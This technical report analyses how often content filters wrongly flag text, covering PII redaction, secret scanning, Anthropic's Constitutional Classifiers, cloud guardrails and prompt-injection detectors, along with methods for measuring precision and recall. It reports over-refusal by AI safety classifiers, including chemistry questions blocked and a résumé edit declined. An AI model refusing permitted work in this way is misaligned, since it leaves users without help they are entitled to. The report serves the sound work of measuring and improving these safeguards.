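Precision is 36% overall, but 17% in mathematical segments and 61% in the rest. The paper's introduction gives different figures for the shares of right and wrong redactions that fall in mathematical segments (22.2% and 55.5%), but their ratio is similar, at 0.40. Both ratios may somewhat overstate how much the segment type helps, because the researchers tuned the segment boundaries on the same sessions to capture as many wrong redactions and as few right ones as they could. The segment type alone isn't enough to decide a case, because a filter that ignored every match in a mathematical segment would lose about a quarter of the correct redactions.

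For the main experiment, the researchers replaced the real personal data with realistic substitutes and restored the wrongly removed text as well as they could. They then compared Presidio with language models under three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt listed the types of personal data to find. A "math-aware" prompt added a warning about numbers in maths lessons, and a "segment-aware" prompt also stated whether each message belonged to a mathematical segment. The table shows some of the results with 95% intervals, which come from resampling whole sessions:

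| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (transformer version) | 0.230 (0.208–0.253) | 0.781 (0.731–0.826) |
| GPT-5.2, basic prompt | 0.759 (0.723–0.795) | 0.707 (0.656–0.759) |
| GPT-5.2, segment-aware | 0.800 (0.760–0.838) | 0.720 (0.670–0.766) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 0.887 (0.863–0.910) | 0.760 (0.706–0.812) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, segment-aware | 0.888 (0.862–0.913) | 0.764 (0.713–0.811) |
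| Claude 4.5 Opus, segment-aware | 0.934 (0.913–0.951) | 0.730 (0.682–0.784) |

The paper reports that the segment-aware models cut false positives by as much as 90% while keeping recall close to Presidio's. But most of the improvement came from using a language model rather than from the segment labels. With the basic prompt, Gemini's precision was already 0.887, and the labels added only 0.001. They helped GPT-5.2 and Claude a little more. The general warning about maths slightly lowered precision for Gemini and Claude. A language model already receives the whole message as input, so it can presumably recognise a sum without a label.

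Gemini with segment labels and the standard version of Presidio had similar recall overall, but Presidio did better in mathematical segments, where it found 72% of the personal data and Gemini found 62%. In the other segments, Gemini found 82% and Presidio 76%.

Presidio's date detector produced 3,386 of the standard version's 4,358 false positives. The sessions contained only a handful of real dates that counted as personal data, so switching off date detection would have raised Presidio's precision from 25% to about 60% with almost no loss of recall. Presidio's FAQ advises users to remove detectors they don't need for their data. Excluding dates, Presidio made 972 false positives and segment-aware Gemini made 174, still 82% fewer.

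The comparison may favour language models, because one helped create the answer key. It classified redactions as right or wrong and wrote the substitutes, and the researchers checked its work on a sample of 100 sessions before using it on all 1,000. Another language model might share its mistakes or detect its substitutes unusually easily. This could explain some of the gap in precision, but it is unlikely to explain the thousands of fractions labelled as dates.

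### GitHub's check on suspected secrets

A password in source code may have no helpful word within 300 characters, but the program has to use it somewhere, which provides another kind of context. In June 2026, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* described a system that looks for that use. An AI detector first picks out strings that might be secrets, including passwords with no fixed format. A language model then determines whether each one should trigger an alert.

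GitHub gives the language model a small amount of information about how the program uses the string, rather than the whole file. For example, the program may store the string in a variable and later put it in an authentication header or pass it to a database client, which suggests a real secret. If the string looks like a placeholder or test data, or the program never uses it, it probably isn't a secret. A keyword window would often miss these connections, because the assignment and the use can be hundreds of lines apart. GitHub found that information from a single file was enough to identify most false positives, and that adding more code introduced noise and raised costs.

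GitHub tested the system on alerts that customers had confirmed as false positives. The system removed 75.76% of them, above its 65% target. The size of the test is unclear. The text mentions "hundreds" of alerts and a chart caption gives 1,500, but no whole number of alerts out of 1,500 rounds to 75.76%.

More importantly, the test set contained no true secrets, so the result doesn't measure recall. A system that rejected every alert would have scored 100%. GitHub reports "strong detection performance" but doesn't give the share of real secrets that the check keeps.

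Suppose that half of the original alerts were real and the check removes 75.76% of the false ones. If it keeps every real secret, precision rises from 50% to 80%. If it wrongly rejects a fifth of the real secrets, precision still rises to 77%. Developers would hardly notice the missing secrets, since these produce no alerts. To measure that loss, GitHub would have to run the check on known secrets as well. It says it is continuing to evaluate the system on larger datasets and live traffic.

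### When the words mislead or are missing

A keyword is useless if it appears everywhere. Microsoft's *Common usage scenarios for sensitive information types* gives the example of an email disclaimer containing the word "confidential". If every email carries the disclaimer, the word is as common near look-alikes as near real targets, and its likelihood ratio is 1. The same can happen with chatbots. If the shop's assistant ends every response with "We accept Visa and Mastercard", almost every order number will have a card keyword within 300 characters. Short responses make the window even less useful, because 300 characters on either side is about 100 words in total, which is often the entire response.

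Real identifiers can also lack a nearby keyword. Microsoft describes large spreadsheets in which Purview misses bank routing numbers because the keyword is more than 300 characters away. If the keyword is in the column heading and each row is 60 characters long, the 300-character window reaches only the first five rows or so. Microsoft suggests accepting the keyword anywhere in the document. That would recover the missing rows, but one mention of "routing number" would then count as evidence for every nine-digit number in the file, and about a tenth of random ones pass the routing checksum. Purview requires a keyword for some identifiers. Its rule for Argentine identity numbers, which have no checksum, has no low-confidence version, so a number without a keyword produces no match.

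Keyword lists cover only some languages. The 2024 list for cards has terms in English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese, but its only Chinese entries are names for the UnionPay card network. A Polish response that introduces a card number with "numer karty" would get low confidence unless it also named a brand such as Visa or included an expiry date. Spacing matters too, so for text that mixes Japanese or Chinese with English, Microsoft advises customers to enter each keyword twice, with and without a space between the scripts.

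A filter that sees only a chatbot's reply also misses any keyword in the user's question. Presidio partly solves this by letting an application pass extra context words along with the text. Microsoft suggests column names or a user's input as sources for these words. In the tutorial, passing the column name "zip" with the text "My code is 90210" raises the score from 0.01 to 0.4.

Context words in the user's question apply to every match in the reply. If a user asks "Which card did I use for my last order?", the word "card" counts as much toward flagging an order number in the reply as it would toward flagging a card number. A language model that reads the question and reply together could tell the two numbers apart, but it would be slower.

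## How often do deployed AI safety classifiers flag real traffic?

The Constitutional Classifiers built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the best documented case of a safety classifier on real traffic. They screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running a language model over every question and reply is slow and expensive, so Anthropic does it only for the few per cent of traffic that a cheaper check flags as suspicious. The published rates for different versions range from 44% down to 0.036%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

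### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of topics that are allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and topics that are forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples from the list, and the researchers used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier rescores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as a score passes the threshold. A long answer therefore has many chances to be wrongly flagged, much as a long list of order numbers has many chances to contain one that passes the Luhn check by chance.

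The paper gives refusal figures for three versions:

| Version | Target | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four weapon types | About 44% |
| Improved | All four weapon types | About 1.74% |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The prototype was built to resist attack and refused 44% of requests, too many for a commercial product. The headline figure of 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate over what Claude's own training already produces, so the total rate was higher. The figure covers only chemical weapons.

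Refusing an extra 0.38% of conversations means 3,800 more refusals per million. The estimate is based on about 19 refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23% to 0.59%. Sharma and colleagues seem to have counted all the extra refusals as false positives, which is probably close to the truth, since few people ask Claude.ai how to make chemical weapons.

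### Chemists get more of the refusals

An average false positive rate over all traffic mostly reflects people who never mention chemistry. The chemical-weapons classifiers had a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test written by experts. If the errors were independent, a student who asked ten GPQA-style questions would have a 95% chance of at least one refusal.

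Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited grasp of difficult chemistry. In their tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while blocking the same share of attacks.

Real users mostly ask easier questions. The researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT exchanges. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase on general traffic. The researchers describe these conversations as benign, but they selected them with a prompt whose only criterion was whether the user wanted chemistry information, so a few of the 34 extra blocks may have been correct.

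Chemistry probably doesn't account for the whole 0.38%. If Claude.ai's chemistry conversations were like WildChat's, they would have to make up 11% of all traffic to produce that many refusals, which seems too high. The researchers also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code or cipher with the model. This is another likely source of refusals, and it may have stopped people who were making puzzles.

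### A cheap probe and a second opinion

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. It handles an exchange in three steps:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe takes the numbers that Claude computes internally anyway, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a small language model trained as a classifier, which reads the prompt and the response together.
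3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The formula for the combined score is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are on a log-odds scale, where zero means even odds. Suppose the probe gives an innocent question about pesticides a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −5. The final score is (0.55 × 3) + (0.45 × −5) = −0.6, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

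The probe is also trained to avoid false positives. Training averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't get a whole answer flagged, and heavily penalises confident flags on harmless text.

Anthropic tried the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%:

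| Outcome | Queries per million |
|---|---|
| Passed by the probe alone | 945,000 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 54,500 |
| Flagged | 500 |

If the probe had made the final decision at that threshold, it would have refused 1 query in 18. The second step cleared 99% of the queries it received. The probe can therefore flag many harmless queries, because a wrong escalation uses only a little computing time and the user still gets an answer.

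An earlier design used a small language model for the first step. It escalated about 10% of traffic but used about 77% of the system's computation because it had to process all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe, which reuses Claude's own calculations, cut the whole system's computation to about an eighth.

A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which is encouraging. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it doesn't show that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes on harmless text. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may account for a large share of the 54,500 cleared escalations. The paper doesn't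 break down the 500 flags by subject.

OpenAI has also used two steps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. Nearly all biology students' questions would therefore go to the second step, and how many were answered would depend almost entirely on how well that step worked.

### Why the old system has two refusal rates

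Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs on production traffic. The cost column counts the computing cost of the oldest design as 100:

| Design | Refusal rate | Refusals per million | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 0.038% | 380 | 150 |
| Two steps, both language models | 0.036% | 360 | 27.8 |
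| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 500 | 3.5 |

The first row uses the 2025 design, but its rate is about a fifth of the published 0.38%. Elsewhere the same paper gives 0.38% as the old system's refusal rate. Both numbers can be right, because they describe different systems:

- **The build.** The 0.073% belongs to Anthropic's later rebuild of the old design, which covers all four weapon types.
- **The threshold.** In 2025, the researchers allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat's longer conversations and a 5% false positive rate on single questions. They set the rebuild's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.
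- **The measurement.** The 0.38% is an increase on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The four newer rates are the share of production queries refused, and a chart caption says they come from the first week after deployment.

The stricter limit on WildChat could explain most of the gap by itself. Broader coverage should have pushed the rate up.

The apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against the rebuild, the drop is 32%. Two of the designs in the table refused less than the final one, but the final one used less compute and resisted attacks better.

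Even these four rates aren't directly comparable, because the designs protected different Claude models, probably at different times, and may have screened different kinds of traffic. A gap like the one between 0.036% and 0.050% could come from differences in users rather than in the classifiers. The paper's text also describes the final system's rate as covering a month of shadow deployment, while the caption describes it as covering the first week of deployment.

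Refusal rates depend on the traffic, since the first two designs had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat but refused 0.073% and 0.038% in production. A company that sets a threshold on public chats can therefore predict the rate on its own traffic only roughly.

### What 0.05% leaves open

The false positive rate can't exceed the flag rate. Even if all 500 flags per million were wrong, the false positive rate would be 0.05%. When Hsu and Berlin capped the flag rate for phone numbers, the cap ruined recall because real phone numbers were so common. Requests for help with weapons are presumably far rarer, so capping flags is a reasonable substitute for capping false positives here.

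It gives almost no information about precision, because Anthropic's papers don't say how many of the 500 were really harmful. Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the system catches them all. A million exchanges then contain 10 harmful ones, and precision is 10 / 500 = 2%. The base rate is an assumption, and others give very different answers:

| Assumed base rate | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Precision |
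|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 499 | 0.2% |

Precision would be even lower if the system missed some harmful exchanges. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught only half of them, precision would be 1%.

Even with a precision of 2%, the classifier would be very strong. At that base rate, an escalation has a likelihood ratio of about 18, and the second step multiplies it by about 112, so a flag is about 2,000 times more likely for a harmful exchange than for a harmless one. Still, 98% of flagged exchanges would be harmless. A company that counted all 500 flags per million as weapons requests it had stopped would overstate the number fifty-fold.

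Anthropic's general summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The error hardly matters at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, because 490 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be of harmless queries. But the summary presents the figure as a measured rate for harmless queries, although nobody appears to have checked whether the flagged queries were harmless.

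### A vendor's test of commercial guardrails

Most companies buy their filters from a cloud provider. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms in early 2025, using the same language model behind each. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults. Unit 42 also did not name the platforms, which makes the results hard to check.

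The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts through each platform with every filter at its strictest setting. The prompts came from public sets of photography requests, encyclopedia questions, maths problems and Python code, plus some with alarming words in innocent uses, such as a question about the term "kill switch". The filters on prompts blocked these numbers:

| Platform | Code review | Maths | Encyclopedia | Images | Total |
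|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 25 | 95 | 6 | 5 | 131 (13.1%) |

The gap between Platforms 1 and 2 could easily be chance, but Platform 3 is clearly different. Its stricter filter blocked only two more harmful prompts than Platform 2's did (114 of 123, compared with 112). Nearly three-quarters of the prompts it wrongly blocked were maths problems, which also caused trouble for the tutoring platform's redaction software. But few customers would choose the strictest setting, so 13.1% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

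The response filters did much better. Platforms 1 and 3 wrongly blocked none, and Platform 2 blocked two (0.2%). Unit 42's summary counts those two as mistakes, but a later passage in its write-up mentions only one blocked response and describes it as truly harmful.

Unit 42 attributes the response filters' low false positive rate to the language model, which rarely wrote anything harmful in reply to a harmless prompt. That explains why the filters had little to catch, but not why they rarely flagged harmless text. A simpler reading is that ordinary answers to ordinary questions don't look dangerous. The test had no questions as hard as GPQA's, on which Anthropic's classifiers performed poorly.

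Unit 42's sample was also too small to compare with Anthropic's figures. Finding no wrong blocks in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, six times the 0.05% in the shadow deployment. And the mix was artificial, with far more Python and mathematics than most chatbots get.

### Wider screening in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for a much wider range of topics. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. According to SC Media, the cybersecurity safeguards use the same two steps, a probe on the model's internal activations and then a classifier. When they flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it and the user gets a notice, so a wrong flag does less harm than it would if the request were refused.

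Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to be cautious and reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the December rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests. That is five times the December rate, but these classifiers cover much broader topics. If flags are concentrated in the same sessions, for example because a biologist gets one on every request, the rate per request could be as high as 5%.

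Flags on Fable 5's traffic were probably concentrated in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model sooner. In August it retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed constitution. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

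The effect on the overall rate depends on biology's share of the fallbacks, which Anthropic hasn't given. If biology caused all of them, the rate would fall from 5% of sessions to 0.75%. If it caused a fifth, the rate would fall only to about 4.2%.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions when Fable 5.1 came out in September. This is probably the August improvement reported again, not a second reduction, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model describes its biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. According to the card's summary, which gives no rates, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

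The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic also deliberately blocks a safety margin of requests around the forbidden topics, even though these requests are very likely harmless. A wrongly suspected student whose request falls within this margin counts as a false positive in the August announcement but not under the system card's definition. The same classifier could therefore have a low or a high false positive rate, depending on the definition.

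Comparable production rates from other large laboratories are hard to find. Outside testers have published some results for Fable 5, but these come from benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows fallback rates that varied widely across benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from users, including one that the model declined to edit an application security architect's résumé. Such reports prove that mistakes happen, but they can't be used to estimate the rate.

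## How should a filter's precision be measured and reported?

Most published precision figures come from labelled test sets, and the most common error is to quote them as if they applied to real traffic. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of targets than real traffic does. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), researchers often keep every example of the rare class but only some of the common one, which makes precision look better than it will be in use.

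Suppose a vendor tests a filter on 1,000 responses with card numbers and 1,000 without. Recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 5%. The filter raises 950 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so precision is 95%. If only 1 response in 1,000 contains a card number, a million responses produce the same 950 correct flags but 49,950 wrong ones, and precision is 1.9%.

### Converting precision to another base rate

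Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend measuring recall and the false positive rate on the test set, then using Bayes' rule to calculate precision for the base rate in real traffic. A buyer who knows only the published precision can do the same conversion with odds:

new odds = published odds × (traffic's base-rate odds / test set's base-rate odds)

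A precision of 95% means the odds that a flag is correct are 19 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 999 in the traffic, so the odds that a flag is correct in the traffic are 19 / 999 = 0.019, a precision of 1.9% again. Buyers need the share of targets in the test set for this conversion, so vendors should always publish it. The conversion fails if the published precision is 100%, because a test with no wrong flags gives only an upper limit on the false positive rate.

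Some teams instead remove targets from the test set until it matches real traffic, which Brabec and colleagues advise against. In the vendor's test, this would leave only one card number, far too few to measure recall. Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and the false positive rate are each known to within 10% of their value, the calculated precision is off by at most 10 percentage points at any base rate. This condition is hard to meet for a good filter, because measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% that closely takes about 380,000 harmless responses.

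In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) estimated precision at different attack rates for detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override the instructions an application gives its model. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the test set. Its precision would be 89% if 1 input in 10 were an attack, 43% at 1 in 100 and 7% at 1 in 1,000.

Even an estimated precision of 7% may be too high, because real harmless inputs may not resemble the ones in the main test, of which the detector flagged about 1.3%. The same detector flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. If 5% of real traffic resembled those prompts, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 3%.

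Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could test the formula against known answers. Their detector looks for jumps in the price of US stock futures and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked the flags against official calendars:

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Flags | Correct | Precision |
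|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays (jobs reports) | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 (inflation reports) | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Bayes' rule predicts a precision of 17.7% on the third set, close to the measured 18.3%. Averaging the precisions from the first two sets would predict 95.5%. The Bayes' rule calculation used the detector's recall on the third set, which a company wouldn't normally know in advance, but using the recall from either of the other sets gives a prediction between 18% and 23%.

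The detector was poor, with a false positive rate of about 36%. This rate couldn't be measured on the Federal Reserve dates because every one of them had a real announcement.

### Checking a sample of flags

Once a filter is in use, a company can measure its precision without any conversion. It draws a random sample from all the flags raised in a period, has people label them, and calculates the share that are correct. Suppose the shop's filter flags 1,000 of a million responses in November, and reviewers find real targets in 40 of 200 randomly chosen flags. The estimate is 20%, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how uncertain it is:

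centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n)

Here p is 0.2, n is 200 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is centred on 20.6% with a half-width of 5.5 points, so precision is plausibly between 15% and 26%. Halving the width takes about four times as many labels. For example, 160 correct out of 800 gives 17% to 23%. The total number of flags hardly affects the width unless the sample covers a large share of them.

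The formula assumes that the flags are independent, which they aren't if many come from one user or message template. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) had this problem when they audited their own injection filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. About two-thirds of their 5,000 test texts consisted of a standard wrapper around another text, usually one from the same collection. For a simple rule engine, the ordinary confidence interval for the false positive rate was 5.0% to 7.4%. When they resampled whole families of related texts instead of single texts, it widened to 4.0% to 8.2%. A company can resample its flags by user or template in the same way.

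Reviewers should also label outputs without knowing the filter's decisions, which can influence theirs. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, used three language models to sort 6,639 incident reports into categories of security risk. For an answer key of 1,200 incidents, a reviewer labelled each one from its text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. If a sample contains only flagged outputs, the reviewer knows the filter's decision on every one. Mixing in some similar unflagged outputs prevents this.

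Precision in Lambros and Wilson's study ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. One category's estimate of 33%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%, was based on a single checked incident. Their method starts by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. One wrong label lowers that average to 33%, so the estimate comes mostly from the starting assumption. Readers can spot such cases only if the number of checked items appears beside each percentage.

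### Estimating what the filter missed

Measuring recall takes far more labelling than measuring precision. Suppose the shop's reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no targets. By the same rule that gave 3 / 600 for the synthetic résumés, up to 3 / 3,000 of unflagged responses could still contain one, or about 1,000 per million. The filter's 1,000 flags include about 200 real targets, so recall could be anywhere from 200 / 1,200 = 17% to 100%. To show that recall was at least 95%, reviewers would have to read about 285,000 unflagged responses without finding a target.

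Stratified sampling uses the filter's scores to make better use of the reviewers' time. Missed targets are more likely to score just below the threshold than near zero, so reviewers read a larger share of the high-scoring responses. If the shop's filter flags scores above 0.9, the 3,000 readings might be divided like this:

| Score | Responses | Read | Targets found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
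| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Below 0.5 | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each response read in the upper band represents 9 responses, and each one read in the lower band represents 495. With these weights, the estimated number of misses is 90, and recall is 200 / (200 + 90) = 69%. Without them, 10 targets in 3,000 readings would imply about 3,300 misses and a recall of 6%.

As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, the estimate is valid even if the scores are inaccurate, because the sampling within each band is random and the weights match the bands' sizes. Good scores make the estimate vary less. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a simulation in which true recall was 0.950. Sampling equally from ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

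In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also gave some items within each band a higher chance of selection, though they were estimating overall error rates rather than recall. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. But choosing by score alone can be worse than random sampling, as it was, slightly, on a breast cancer dataset.

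The weighted estimate is right on average, but most individual audits will overstate recall when a few misses have very low scores. If 100 targets lie in the lower band, a sample of 2,000 would contain none of them 82% of the time. If it contained one, that response would add 495 estimated misses and cut the shop's recall from 69% to 25%. Even when the sample contains none, the lower band could still hold about 1,500 misses. The shop's audit is therefore good evidence that recall is below 95%, but it can't rule out a recall of 10%.

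### Planting known targets

A method that takes less work is to plant known targets in test traffic and count how many the filter flags. If the shop plants 400 responses with card numbers or access tokens and the filter flags 380, recall on the planted items is 95%, with a confidence interval from 92% to 97%. The interval is narrow because it leaves out the main source of error, which is that planted targets differ from real ones.

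Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured how large that difference can be. Their filter flagged 86.2% of the original attack texts but 99.9% of a group made almost entirely by inserting texts into one template. When they tested the same attacks with and without wrappers, the wrappers raised recall from 86% to 98%. The attack wrappers contained suspicious phrases of their own, such as "hidden instruction", while the wrapper for harmless texts was neutral. A rule that checked only the opening words, not the attack itself, had 73% recall with no false positives, while the rule engine with 93 patterns had 61% recall.

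Planted targets usually make recall look too high, because a team plants the kinds of target it has thought of and has often built the filter to catch those same kinds. They can also make recall look too low if the team makes up card numbers with invalid check digits. Planted targets are still useful for noticing when an update breaks a filter, since the team can run the same items every day. A test set without targets, like the one GitHub used for its check on suspected secrets, can't measure recall.

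### ROC and precision-recall curves

Precision and recall describe a filter at one threshold. To compare filters across all thresholds, researchers often plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows recall against the false positive rate. A precision-recall curve shows precision against recall. The area under either curve summarizes the filter's performance in one number, and a perfect filter has an area of 1. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve, but an area equal to only the base rate under the precision-recall curve.

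In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for using the precision-recall curve when targets are rare. They compared two sets of 20 items, each with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. Precision was 0.6 in the set with ten targets and 0.33 in the set with five. Both results fall at the same point on an ROC plot, so a reader could miss the difference in precision.

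Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, regard it as a strength that the ROC curve doesn't change with the base rate. In their simulation, the same point on a classifier's ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with 1 target for every 9 harmless items, and 0.39 with 1 for every 99. They argue that the ROC curve describes the classifier, while the precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one particular dataset. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision at each point on the ROC curve.

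*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when targets are rare. It proves that the ROC area weights all false positives equally, while the precision-recall area weights the false positive rate at each threshold by 1 / flag rate. The weight is 1,000 at a threshold that flags 0.1% of items and 10 at one that flags 10%, so mistakes among the highest scores count most. Whether that is desirable depends on how much harm false positives and misses do, not on rarity alone.

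They found 424 papers that made the disputed claim, 167 of them without a citation. The paper most often cited for it, by Davis and Goadrich in 2006, argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but did not make the disputed claim about the area under the curve. As *Resolving power* (2023) explains, Davis and Goadrich proved that if one classifier's curve is better everywhere on either the ROC plot or the precision-recall plot, it is also better everywhere on the other. The two areas can therefore rank classifiers differently only when the curves cross.

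McDermott and colleagues also warn that tuning a model to maximize the area under the precision-recall curve can be unfair. If one group has far fewer targets than another, the change that increases the area most can affect only the group with more targets. A company that tuned its filter this way could improve it for a billing assistant and neglect a general one.

A company can't learn much about a filter for rare targets from the area under either the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve. Nine-tenths of the ROC plot's width covers false positive rates above 10%, where a service with a million responses a day would get about 100,000 or more wrong flags daily. The precision-recall area depends on the test set's base rate, and Brabec and colleagues show that changing that rate can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Richardson and colleagues suggest using only the part of the ROC curve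 where the false positive rate is below a limit such as 10%. Switching to this measure can also change the ranking. Shire and Kim's best detector was slightly ahead of another on precision-recall area (0.9985 to 0.9979) but behind it on this part of the ROC curve (0.850 to 0.937).

Reporting a filter's recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is simpler. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall for injection detectors at a 1% false positive rate. It sets each threshold on the same harmless items used for evaluation, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. One of its test sets has 585 harmless items, so a 1% limit allows five false positives, and measuring a 0.1% limit would take a much larger set.

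Measuring a detector at low false positive rates can change how good it appears. In *PromptShield* (2025), the detector PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at one threshold while wrongly blocking about 3% of harmless inputs. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, PromptGuard's precision at that threshold would be under 1%.

### Does a referral count as a detection?

Some filters refer doubtful cases to a human reviewer instead of deciding them, and the reported rates depend on how the researchers count these referrals. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş first released their audit in April 2026 and have since corrected it using a run from August. Their filter produced these outcomes:

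| | Attacks | Harmless texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 1,525 |
| Referred to a reviewer | 3,269 | 155 | 3,424 |
| Blocked | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Total | 3,479 | 1,521 | 5,000 |

The same run gives two very different sets of results:

| | Referrals count as detections | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| Recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Precision | 94.88% | 54.90% |

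A vendor could report the recall from the first column and the false positive rate from the second, and both numbers would be real. Neither column shows that the filter referred 68.5% of all texts to a reviewer.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say that this referral rate would rule the filter out of most deployments. But 70% of their test texts were attacks. If 1 text in 1,000 were an attack, the filter would refer about 10% of traffic, which is still more than most companies could review. Precision, counting referrals as positives, would fall from 95% to 0.8%.

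The 1.51% is a poor measure of the detector itself. All 23 wrong blocks came from a guard designed to check the model's output, which the software had mistakenly run on the start of each input. The guard blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password, for example. 24 of the 28 correct blocks happened within the first 48 requests, while the software was still calibrating its thresholds. The researchers found these faults only because they had kept a record of every decision.

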